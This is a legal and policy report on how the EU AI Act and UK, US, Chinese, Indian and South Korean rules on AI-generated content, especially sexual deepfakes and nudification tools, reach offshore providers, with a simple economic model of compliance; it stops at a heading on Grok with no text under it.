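# The extraterritorial reach of AI content rules and what determines compliance

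## AI content rules, jurisdiction and the forms compliance takes

An AI content rule is a legal duty about material that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or altered. Some rules ban a tool or its output, some require a label, and some require a platform to take the material down. Governments in Europe, Asia and North America now have such rules, but many of the services that make the material operate from other countries. A state can write a law that covers anyone in the world, but it can usually enforce it only against people, companies and property within its borders. A foreign provider can therefore be subject to a rule that no one can enforce against it.

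The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Treppoz (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, reads the Act as also covering an Indian provider that only offers output used in the EU. Treppoz is much less confident about enforcement. A French judge could in theory order the worldwide removal of a deepfake (a realistic AI imitation of a real person), but the order might be weak if an American court had to recognise it.

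An offshore provider is a person or firm that offers an AI service, or its output, in a country where it has no office, staff or assets. The label depends on the country, so a British company with Australian customers may be offshore in Australia but not in Britain.

### Bans, labels and removals

According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, the Act criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a nudification tool, meaning an AI service that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the test is whether a reasonable person would think someone had made or supplied the tool for that use. A separate British offence covers creating a fake intimate image of an adult.

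Amendments in force in India since February 2026 require social media platforms to label AI content clearly, as Hairsine (2026) reported in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*. The same amendments give platforms three hours to remove unlawful content once an authority flags it, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, so one instrument can impose both labelling and removal duties.

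The American removal duty covers less content and gives platforms more time. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform that receives a valid request has 48 hours to remove an intimate image shared without consent and any known identical copies. The Act treats AI forgeries like real photographs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the duty in May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

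These rules apply to different people. The British ban applies to whoever makes or supplies the tool, while the Indian and American duties apply to the platform that carries the result. The AI Act's disclosure duty for deepfakes applies to the deployer, the person or firm that uses the AI system. The difference matters when a service is offshore, because a victim can use the American removal process without knowing who made the image or which tool made it, but a prosecutor has to find the toolmaker to convict them.

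### Jurisdiction to prescribe, to adjudicate and to enforce

Lawyers split a state's authority into three parts because different limits apply to each. The usual definitions come from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practitioners that restates US law. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) quotes them from the Institute's 2018 restatement. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make its law apply to given people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply that law to someone, mainly through courts and administrative tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel compliance, and this is the part that normally stops at the border.

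Take an invented image generator called Marigold. Its users are in France, the company is in Uruguay, and it rents servers in Kenya.

All three countries have some claim to prescribe law for Marigold. Uruguay can regulate a company on its soil, Kenya can base its claim on the machines there, and France relies on effects. The institute's earlier edition, the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, accepts a state's authority over conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect on its territory. The newer wording, reproduced in *Territorial Principle* on the open casebook site H2O, mentions only conduct that actually has such an effect. Any link of this kind, whether users, targeting or effects, is called a connecting factor.

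The limits on a state's power to prescribe rules are loose. The 2018 edition requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, and Ryngaert complains that the drafters never defined it. Some territorial links may be too weak to count. Ryngaert's example is a foreign transaction whose only tie to the United States is that dollars cleared through an American bank account. Kenya's claim over Marigold, which rests on rented servers alone, looks open to a similar objection. The 1987 edition also barred a state from regulating where doing so would be unreasonable given the interests of other states. The 2018 edition treats reasonableness only as a principle that American courts use to interpret American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states follow the 1987 rule for it to be customary international law, but argues that general principles such as non-intervention and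 proportionality still support some restraint. These limits give Marigold little defence against France, whose own public uses the service, and they don't protect it from conflicting duties. Treppoz points out that a provider may have to obey both its home state and the EU, and that nothing in the EU's rules settles a contradiction between them.

A French court could probably also hear a case if, for example, a user made a fake nude of a woman who lives in Lyon. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2011 that a person whose personality rights are infringed online may sue for all of the damage at the centre of her interests, usually her home. The regulation behind that ruling does not apply to defendants outside the EU, so French jurisdiction rules would apply to a claim against Marigold. Treppoz expects them to give much the same answer, since most legal systems accept a claim at the place of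 the harm. On this reasoning, the court could then order removal everywhere.

France then has to enforce the order, but Marigold's bank account, director and servers are all outside the country. Uruguay could arrest the director and Kenya could seize the servers, but each would act under its own law and for its own reasons. France can ask a Uruguayan court to recognise the judgment. It can also act through any intermediary within its reach, meaning a firm that Marigold depends on, such as an app store, search engine, host, payment company or model supplier.

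### Four kinds of offshore actor

How much that weakness matters depends on who runs the service. Large commercial providers have known owners, revenue in many countries and plans to stay in business, so a regulator usually has something to threaten even where they have no local office. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, reserves its strictest duties for services used by more than a tenth of the EU's roughly 450 million people, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to King & Spalding's *The Global Content Regulation Landscape* (2025).

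Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that sexual deepfakes are mostly hosted on small, often offshore sites rather than on large platforms. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found such material linked to 50 members, 46 of them women. Because the sample consisted of sites already known for sexual or leaked images, the search documents the small sites well but cannot show how much of the problem is on large platforms.

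Small commercial providers often have little more than a company and a way of taking money. Regulators can write to them, with mixed results. In 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warned a British company whose three nudification services drew about 100,000 Australian visits a month, and the company withdrew from Australia. A provider in Argentina did not answer eSafety's first approach, according to Digital Watch's *Australia’s regulator targets AI-nudify platform over child safety and deepfake risks*. The company may also close. After Ofcom, the British communications regulator, investigated and fined a small nudification firm, BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that the firm had recently applied to be struck off the UK company register.

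A regulator cannot fine an operator it cannot identify. It can act only against what it can see, such as a web address, a host or a payment account. An operator who loses one of these loses money and time but does not go to prison.

State-backed operators may go unpunished even when they are easy to identify, because the government that could punish them supports them. Many work on influence operations, which are covert, coordinated efforts to sway a foreign public. They do not need paying customers in the target country, so they lose little if they are excluded from its market.

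The categories can blur. A small firm can stop publishing its owner's name, and a state can hire a commercial one.

### What a provider can do about a rule

| Response | In the country that made the rule | In other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Global compliance | The provider obeys | The provider applies the same rule |
| Local compliance | The provider obeys | The service stays as it was |
| Geoblocking | The provider refuses users who appear to be there | The service stays as it was |
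| Withdrawal | The provider leaves the market instead of changing the service | The service stays as it was |
| Compliance in appearance only | The provider adds a notice or form, and the banned output remains available | The service stays as it was, perhaps with the same notice |
| Displacement | The activity moves to another name, host, payment method or provider | The activity may move there too |
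| Open refusal | The provider carries on and disputes or ignores the rule | The service stays as it was |

Global compliance benefits people abroad the most, but it also provokes the most political resistance. In May 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who demand that American platforms adopt global content moderation policies, as King & Spalding note. Local compliance avoids this resistance and is often all the law requires. Ofcom closed its case against a foreign pornography company after the company introduced age checks, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into whether Score Internet Group LLC has failed to comply*. Checks for British visitors alone would presumably have been enough.

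An online service that decides to withdraw from a country usually does so by geoblocking, which means blocking internet (IP) addresses that appear to come from that country. A provider can also geoblock without withdrawing, for example by blocking British visitors for a month while it builds an age check. Regulators cannot always tell whether an unavailable service has withdrawn. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Yolobit* (2026) records that one file-sharing service went offline in Britain in June 2025, and apparently more widely, and that Ofcom kept monitoring it for ten months before closing the case.

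The best evidence of compliance in appearance only comes from Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. Nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still open to visitors in Germany and Italy on 2 December 2026, the day the ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect. The main change the sites made to comply appeared to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. In a test of ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist, none rejected the picture for its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test could not establish a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the picture showed nobody real, but it makes it hard to believe that the checkbox stops anyone. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either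 to see fully how the sites process uploads or to have a lawful way to test them with real photographs that people have donated.

Displacement and compliance can occur together. eSafety acknowledged that the three services that left Australia in 2025 later relaunched under a new owner, this time with mandatory age checks. Open refusal is easier to recognise. In the familiar British case, Ofcom (2025) fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to engage with the regulator.

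### Why withdrawal can satisfy a regulator

A national regulator is responsible for protecting people in its own country, so a provider that leaves has usually removed the risk under investigation. Most of the British evidence concerns age checks and illegal files, not AI specifically, but the regulator, Ofcom, handles nudification sites under the same Act. Ofcom closed a case against a file-sharing service after the service restricted British visitors, reasoning that people in the UK were now less likely to encounter illegal content (*Investigation into the provider of Krakenfiles*, 2025). It ended another case without deciding whether the provider had broken the law, because the case was no longer an administrative priority (*Investigation into Duplanto Ltd's compliance*).

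Blocking British users does not always spare a provider from a fine for earlier breaches. Ofcom took the small nudification firm's block into account but still fined it £50,000. In July 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £600,000 for missing age checks, although the site had by then blocked British visitors, and a further £30,000 for responding late to an information request (Ofcom, 2026).

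Whether a site's withdrawal from a country reduces harm there depends on whom the rule protects. An age check protects the visitor, so if British children can no longer open a site, the rule has achieved its purpose in Britain. A ban on nudification tools protects the person in the photograph, who may never visit the site. Withdrawal stops local users from making such images there, but someone in another country can still upload her picture and post the result where her neighbours and employer will see it. The sites that Mantzarlis examined had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide, so even a complete block on EU visitors would leave about five-sixths of the traffic.

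Geoblocks are imperfect. Ofcom closed four investigations into file-sharing platforms in October 2025 after the platforms blocked British users, but *UK online safety watchdog's pragmatic enforcement stance leaves room for doubt* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported warnings that people bypass such blocks easily. Ofcom also cautioned that geoblocking was not a complete solution. Providers can lift a block at any time, and Ofcom keeps a watchlist of sites that restrict British access.

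Official counts can combine services that left a country with services that changed to comply with its rules. In June 2026 three more nudification services withdrew from Australia after enforcement action over missing age checks, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*. MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026) reports that this brought the total to seven of the country's most-used services "either offline or complying". Because the rule concerned age checks, a complying service could still turn photographs into nude images for adults.

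## Checking whether a rule covers a provider abroad

Whether an AI content rule covers a foreign provider depends first on what the provider does, and only then on where its users or output are. Most rules set their reach separately for each role, so it helps to check in this order:

1. Identify the role: provider, deployer or platform. One firm can hold several.
2. Find the connecting factor for that role.
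3. Look for exemptions, such as those for private use or open-source software.
4. Check the start dates, including any grace period for existing systems or content.
5. See whether the provider must appoint a local representative, someone in the country whom the regulator can contact and sometimes hold liable.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the roles in the AI Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not users pay. A company that retrains another firm's image generator and launches it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system.

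A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, deciding what to use it for and how. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake of a celebrity is a deployer, but a client that only ordered the advertisement and left decisions about AI to the agency is not. A platform or broadcaster that only carries other people's AI content is neither a provider nor a deployer, although the Commission encourages such firms to preserve labels and other laws may require more.

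The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. A man who makes a fake nude of a former partner and posts it therefore has no duties under the Act, and his victim has to rely on national criminal and civil law. The exemption ends if he regularly earns money from the activity, and it never covers the company that supplied the tool.

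### Placing on the market, and output used in the Union

Article 2 covers offshore providers in two situations, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. It applies to providers that place a system on the EU market or put it into service there, and to foreign providers and deployers "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. A provider does not necessarily do this by running a website that Europeans can open. National authorities enforce the AI Act through the EU's general product surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. Under Article 6 of that regulation, an online offer counts as an offer in the EU if it targets users there. The recitals give examples of evidence for this, such as the languages and means of payment available. For an AI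 app, prices in euros and a German sales page would be good evidence of targeting.

The output test reaches further, and the Commission applies it differently to providers and deployers. A foreign provider that does not offer its system in the EU should not come under the Act merely because of "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use". A foreign deployer comes under the labelling duty if it foresees that its output will spread in the EU. The Commission gives the example of posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet. The deployer is exempt only if the content reaches Europeans through channels that it could not foresee or control.

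This reading is very wide for deployers. A Brazilian agency that posts a deepfake advertisement in Portuguese, for Brazilian customers, on an open website would apparently have to label it under EU law. By comparison, the EU's data protection regulation covers foreign firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which might prefer a test closer to whether the deployer targets people in the EU.

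The output test is also hard to reconcile with the definitions. The Commission defines a provider as someone who places a system on the EU market or puts it into service. If that is right, a foreign company that has done neither is not a provider, and it is unclear which providers the output test adds to the rule's scope. The Commission evidently thinks it adds some, since it discusses foreign providers whose systems are not on the EU market. A company that relied on the definition to argue that it is not a provider would be taking a risk, though the argument is serious.

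### The marking and deepfake duties

Article 50 gives providers and deployers separate duties. A provider of a system that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect its origin. Systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input are exempt from this duty. A deployer that makes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial in a way that people can perceive when they first encounter it, so a notice in the terms of use is not enough. For artistic and satirical works, the disclosure can be less intrusive.

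Deployers must also disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

These duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking output. Nobody has to label a deepfake made before 2 August. For text, the date of publication also matters, so an article generated in July and published in September needs a label.

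Releasing an AI system as open source does not exempt the provider from Article 50, but the Commission distinguishes between a system and its components. Someone who publishes only a model under a free and open-source licence, without an application around it, has no marking duty, although the Commission encourages model developers to build marking into their models.

### The ban on sexual deepfake and child abuse tools

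Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) added two prohibited practices to Article 5 of the AI Act. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent, but allows work such as police investigations and safety testing where national law provides a defence.

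A provider breaches either ban if the purpose of its system is to produce the prohibited material. A provider of a general image generator or chatbot is in breach only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer is in breach only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material, so it does not breach the bans by producing the material accidentally or by using a badly protected system lawfully.

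The safeguards exception therefore helps only the makers of general tools, not those whose tools are designed to undress people without their consent. The recitals, which explain the law's intentions, list safeguards such as cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. These measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them and respond to misuse that it observes or others report.

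It is still undecided how well the safeguards must work. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) cites prompt blocking at OpenAI and Google as an existing measure and adds that users can get around it. The wording "reliably prevent" suggests that a filter with known workarounds is inadequate, while "sufficiently reduce" suggests that some failures are tolerable. A regulator would probably look at how easily ordinary users get around the safeguards and how quickly the company blocks a workaround once it is reported.

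A tool intended to make intimate images can be lawful if the people depicted consent. Under the recitals, such a tool should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. The checkboxes that Mantzarlis found on nudification sites record only the uploader's claim of consent, so they seem to fall well short of that standard.

The adult ban covers a picture only if it depicts the face, voice or body realistically, although the setting can be absurd. It does not cover cartoonish bodies, or partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. It covers an edit to an existing intimate image only if the edit increases the exposure or changes the sexual activity, so brightening the picture is allowed.

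Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on them the same day, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The draft complements the Commission's general guidelines on prohibited practices, which are not binding, according to *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*. A provider that needs an answer before the final version appears has to work from the regulation and its recitals.

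The output test is also hard to apply together with Article 5, which prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Suppose a nudification site blocks every European visitor, but its customers elsewhere send their images to people in the EU. Article 2 may bring the site within the Act because people use its output in the EU. But the site no longer supplies anything on the EU market, so it is hard to say which of the three prohibited acts it has committed. On the plain wording, a real and complete block looks like a good defence.

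### Representatives, regulators and fines in the EU

Neither Article 5 nor Article 50 of the AI Act requires a foreign company to appoint a representative. The Act places that duty on providers of high-risk systems (Article 22) and providers of general-purpose AI models (Article 54). An image app may still need a representative under Article 13 of the Digital Services Act, which requires foreign hosts and platforms that offer services in the EU to appoint one and lets authorities hold the representative liable.

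National authorities and the AI Office, part of the Commission, share enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office is solely responsible for most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and for systems embedded in very large platforms or search engines. A national authority, such as the Bundesnetzagentur in Germany, will normally oversee a small offshore app built on someone else's model.

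The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a breach of the bans, and €15 million or 3% for a breach of Article 50. The higher figure is the limit for large companies, but *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies. A nudification firm with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000 for breaking the ban. It is unclear from the wording what the limit is for a new company with no turnover in the preceding year.

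### Rules outside the EU

The UK's Online Safety Act covers services with "links with the United Kingdom". Under section 4 of the Act as passed in 2023, a platform or search engine has such links if it has a significant number of UK users, if the UK is one of its target markets, or if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them. The Act does not define a "significant number". The third test has no minimum number of users, so the Act can cover a small foreign site.

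A service that publishes its own pornography, including AI-generated images, comes under a separate part of the Act, for which only the first two links count. That part requires age checks, so a site could comply with it and still break the criminal law on nudification tools.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 relies on criminal offences, which courts presume to have a narrower territorial reach. An English offence generally covers conduct abroad only if Parliament has extended it, but it can also apply when a substantial part of the activity took place in England. In *R v Sheppard and Whittle* (2010), the Court of Appeal upheld convictions for racially inflammatory material on a Californian server because the defendants had written and uploaded it in England. A foreign toolmaker, by contrast, does all its work abroad, and only its customer is in England. Prosecutors could argue that the supply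 takes place where the customer receives the service, and the defence would answer that it takes place where the company operates.

The removal duty in the American Take It Down Act covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content, or that regularly publish intimate images shared without consent. The Act has no territorial test of its own, but the FTC enforces it with its ordinary powers, which cover foreign commercial conduct that causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States or involves material conduct there. A foreign platform with American users could meet that test when it ignores an American victim's removal request. The duty does not cover a generator that publishes nothing, so it is poorly suited to most nudification tools.

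China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025. DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026) describes them as arguably the most comprehensive labelling regime in the world. Providers must apply a visible label and either hidden metadata or a watermark, and platforms must stop users from removing the labels. The measures reach providers abroad through China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Those rules also let the internet regulator arrange technical measures, such as blocking, against non-compliant services from abroad. A foreign company would also have to meet Chinese requirements for licences, algorithm filings and user identity checks, which may be a bigger obstacle than the labels.

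India's duties apply to intermediaries, which under Indian law include hosts, platforms and, since the 2026 amendments, those that offer tools for making synthetic content. A company that runs its own generator and hosts nothing for others could dispute that it is an intermediary. Section 75 of India's Information Technology Act extends the law to contraventions abroad that involve a computer or network in India, which presumably includes a user's phone. Large social media platforms must also appoint compliance and grievance officers who live in India. The main sanction is the loss of protection from liability for what users post, which is a greater threat to a platform with a large Indian business than to a company that already ignores Indian courts.

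South Korea's AI Basic Act has the simplest test, covering conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Businesses that offer generative AI must tell users about it and label the output, with a clear notice for realistic fakes. A foreign company above thresholds for revenue or users must appoint a Korean representative. As passed, the Act caps the administrative fine at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government announced a grace period on fines of at least a year from January 2026.

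| Rule and start date | Duty | Connecting factor | Local representative | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 bans (December 2026) | Not to supply or use tools for non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | EU market, or output used in the EU | Not under Article 5 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (August 2026) | Providers mark output; deployers disclose deepfakes | EU market, or output used in the EU | Not under Article 50 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
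| UK Online Safety Act (main duties from 2025) | Platforms act on illegal content; pornography services check ages | UK users or target market; for platforms, also a material risk of harm | No | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Not to make, adapt or supply nudification tools | Ordinary criminal jurisdiction, subject to any extension by Parliament | Not applicable | Criminal conviction |
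| US Take It Down Act (platform duty from May 2026) | Platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | Foreseeable injury or material conduct in the US | No | $53,088 per violation |
| China's labelling measures (September 2025) | Visible labels and hidden marks | Service to the public in mainland China | Not in the measures, but licences and filings apply | Fines, suspension or criminal referral |
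| India's synthetic-content rules (February 2026) | Labels; removal within three hours of an official notice | A computer or network in India | Resident officers for large social platforms | Loss of protection for users' content |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (January 2026) | Notice to users; labels on generated output | Effect on the Korean market or users | Yes, above size thresholds | 30 million won |

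A rule can cover a wide range of foreign providers without carrying a heavy penalty. South Korea claims authority over almost any foreign service with Korean users, but its maximum fine is less than half of what the United States can impose for a single violation.

### An app sold to EU users from Hong Kong

Suppose a Hong Kong company sells a photo app by subscription, with prices in euros and a listing in the German and French app stores. The company is a provider that has placed the app on the EU market, so being based in Hong Kong does not exempt it. If the app generates new images, the company must mark them. An app that only crops and brightens photographs can use the exception for standard editing.

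If the company advertises the app for undressing people, the ban applies regardless of its safeguards, unless the company can show that the people in the pictures consented. If the app is a general editor that also produces nudes on request, whether the ban applies depends on how reproducible this is and what the company has done to prevent it. Most customers will be private individuals with no duty to label what they make.

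The company could withdraw from the EU and block users there. Subscribers who then disguise their location would probably count as unauthorised users, provided that the block is genuine. If the company keeps renewing European subscriptions, a regulator could reasonably conclude that it is still operating in the EU market.

### An image made abroad and later posted in the EU

Suppose the Brazilian agency mentioned earlier makes a deepfake of a footballer in September 2026. If it posts the video on its own public website, it is a deployer under the Commission's reading and must label the video. If it instead shows the video only at a private event in São Paulo, and a guest films the screen and posts the clip in Portugal, the agency has no duty to label it, because it neither foresaw nor controlled how the video reached the EU. Neither the guest, who did not use the AI system, nor the platform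 that carries the clip is a deployer.

The company behind the video generator is probably not covered either, if it does not offer the tool in the EU, because the use there was incidental. So it is possible that nobody had a duty under the AI Act to label a deepfake that thousands of Europeans have seen. The Commission says national authorities can still treat the output itself as non-compliant, but it does not explain what an authority could do with that finding when no one is responsible for the output.

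If the image is sexual, the victim can still use the American removal process, no matter where the image was made. Similarly, whether the Online Safety Act applies depends on the platform's link to the UK.

### An open-weight model modified by a third party

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control. Suppose a developer releases an image model that refuses to produce nudes, and someone else retrains it to remove the refusals and offers the result through a website. The website's operator is the provider of a new system, and the ban applies if the intended customers include Europeans. Köver also reads the new rules as making whoever removes the safeguards responsible for the modified system.

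The original developer's position is less certain. Article 5 applies to AI systems, and a bare model may not be one. If the developer released a complete application, its position depends on whether the misuse required "significant technical modification". Months of retraining surely qualify. Installing a small add-on file published by a stranger takes minutes and no expertise, and the regulation does not specify whether significance depends on the technical change or the effort involved. According to the recitals, open-source developers can do less to correct misuse after release and are expected to take only the corrective measures that are reasonable for that kind of distribution. AlgorithmWatch, a German civil society organisation, had warned against making developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others, according to Köver.

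The person who modifies the model may never run a website. A hobbyist who uploads the altered weights for free, under a pseudonym, has arguably supplied a component rather than a system, and may not be acting commercially. Someone who downloads the weights for private use is also outside the Act. The ban applies most clearly to a business that turns the model into a service for customers, and is weakest where people share the model among themselves.

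## Estimating what a provider loses by refusing

A provider subject to a rule can obey it, leave the country or carry on as before. A simple decision model helps predict which it will choose.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | Yearly profit from the country that made the rule |
| W | Yearly profit worldwide, including V |
| C | Yearly cost of local compliance, including lost sales |
| q | Probability that enforcement succeeds |
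| F | Collectable penalty, the part of a fine that the state can in practice make the provider pay |
| s | Share of W that the provider loses if intermediaries cut it off |

The three choices then have these values:

- Complying yields V − C.
- Leaving yields 0.
- Refusing yields V − q(F + sW).

A provider that leaves keeps its income from other countries. The model treats this outcome as zero and measures the other two choices against it.

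The provider refuses if the expected loss, q(F + sW), is smaller than both V and C. Otherwise it complies if C is less than V and leaves if C is greater. A photo app that earns $1 million a year in a country and could add labels for $50,000 should comply once its expected loss from refusing passes $50,000. If compliance cost $2 million, the app would leave once that loss passed $1 million, and heavier enforcement would not make it comply. Enforcement can make refusal unattractive, but whether the provider then complies or leaves depends on what the rule requires.

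### A nudification site and the EU ban

In July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reviewed 85 nudification websites and gave what they believed was the first estimate of the industry's turnover. The estimate was as much as $36 million a year, according to Thred's *AI ‘nudify’ websites are reportedly making millions*, which averages about $424,000 per site. If 17% of that comes from the EU, roughly the EU's share of visits to the biggest sites, V is about $70,000. C is at least as large as V, because the banned output is the product. Since the owner would gain nothing or lose money by complying, the real choice is between leaving and refusing.

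If the only threat is a 1% chance of losing $424,000 to a fine, the expected loss is $4,240 and the owner refuses to comply. If there is a 30% chance that intermediaries cut the site off, costing it 80% of its worldwide income, the expected loss is about $102,000. That is more than the EU business is worth, so the owner leaves the EU. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good measurements of the real ones. The table adds three cases in which enforcement is certain to succeed.

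| What the owner expects | Expected loss | Value of refusing, compared with leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a fine equal to a year's income | $4,240 | $66,000 |
| Certain payment of the maximum EU fine for a firm this small | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Certain loss of all income worldwide for one month | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Certain blocking for a year, in the EU only | $70,000 | $0 |
| 30% chance of losing 80% of worldwide income | $102,000 | −$32,000 |

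The maximum fine in the second row, 7% of turnover for a company this small, is less than half of what the average site in this illustration earns from the EU in a year. A regulator could fine the site again the next year, but would have to find the owner and collect the money each time.

Blocking the site inside the EU also gives the owner no reason to leave early. A block takes away at most the EU income, which the owner would also lose by leaving, so the owner does better to stay and collect that income until the block comes. A worldwide cut-off is a greater threat, but only if it lasts. A site that fully recovers under another name within two months loses about a sixth of its yearly income, roughly what it would lose by staying out of the EU for a year.

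The dollar figures are rough for several reasons:

- The calculation treats revenue as profit. Sites pay for computing, payment processing and marketing. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes schemes that give partners a share of revenue for bringing in customers; one service claims that its scheme has generated $2.6 million for affiliates, which Graphika could not verify.
- An equal division hides large differences between sites. The estimate also appears to rest on the income of only 18 of the 85 sites, in which case the average for those would be nearer $2 million.
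- The EU's share of visits may differ from its share of sales, and the traffic figures come from a different set of sites more than a year later.
- A site is not always a separate business. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that a smaller number of connected operators often run the sites, so one enforcement action might cost an owner several of them.

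Some of these errors matter less than they seem to. When the fine is negligible, the owner should leave if q × s is greater than V/W, the country's share of the business. With a 17% share and an 80% loss, the break-even probability is about 21%, whether the site makes $40,000 a year or $4 million. Profit margins also cancel out if they are similar everywhere. They do matter when fines are significant, because the law bases fines on turnover. A site with a 20% profit margin makes about $14,000 a year in profit from the EU, so a $30,000 fine that the state could collect would be a good reason to leave.

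The same reasoning suggests that a small country should be able to drive a provider out more easily, since the provider gives up less by leaving. Britain accounted for about 2% of visits to the ten largest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's data, so an expected loss of just over 2% of worldwide income should have been enough to make those sites leave. Yet 163 of the 181 sites the institute identified appeared to be accessible from Britain on 1 April 2026, and only two of those verified that users were adults. Most owners seem either to have expected a smaller loss or not to have considered British law.

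### When a provider applies one country's rule everywhere

A provider that decides to comply must also decide whether to apply the rule to users in other countries. Doing so may lose it customers, but running two versions of the service costs money and can lead to mistakes. The provider should apply the rule worldwide if the profit it would lose elsewhere is less than the cost of running two versions.

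Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the best-known form of this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book of that title. Companies often follow EU rules worldwide although the EU does not require it. Bradford gives five conditions:

- The market is large, so companies do not want to leave it.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
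- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that obeys them usually satisfies other countries too.
- The target of the rule cannot easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they live, whereas a bank can book a transaction in another country.
- The company cannot cheaply divide its product or conduct between markets, for legal, technical or economic reasons.

In the decision model, a large market means a high V, and a capable regulator means a high q and F. The last condition, which concerns the cost of separate versions, is the one AI services most often fail to meet.

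Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the EU's AI rules would probably spread in this way. Their case is most convincing where a rule affects how a company builds the underlying model, since training a second model for one region is expensive. The duty to mark AI output could also spread, because a developer that has built an invisible mark into its image generator for European users has little reason to remove it for Canadians, who will rarely notice it.

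Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution was more doubtful in *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* (2022). He expected a strong effect on AI built into international platforms, but a weaker one on systems that companies adapt to local customers, such as hiring software. Content rules are also harder to extend abroad, because a provider can leave the model unchanged and filter requests by the user's apparent country. X, Elon Musk's social network, already restricts other content by country. In May 2026 it promised Ofcom that it would restrict access in Britain to accounts run by or for terrorist groups banned there, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026).

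For a nudification site, worldwide compliance would mean closing the business, while blocking European IP addresses costs almost nothing, so no increase in European enforcement would make it follow the EU ban everywhere. The condition that consumers stay in the regulated market also holds less well online. A European cannot easily import a car that fails EU safety tests, but can disguise their location or run an open-weight model at home. A rule can therefore change the behaviour of every large company in the market and still leave the banned output available.

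### Grok in January 2026

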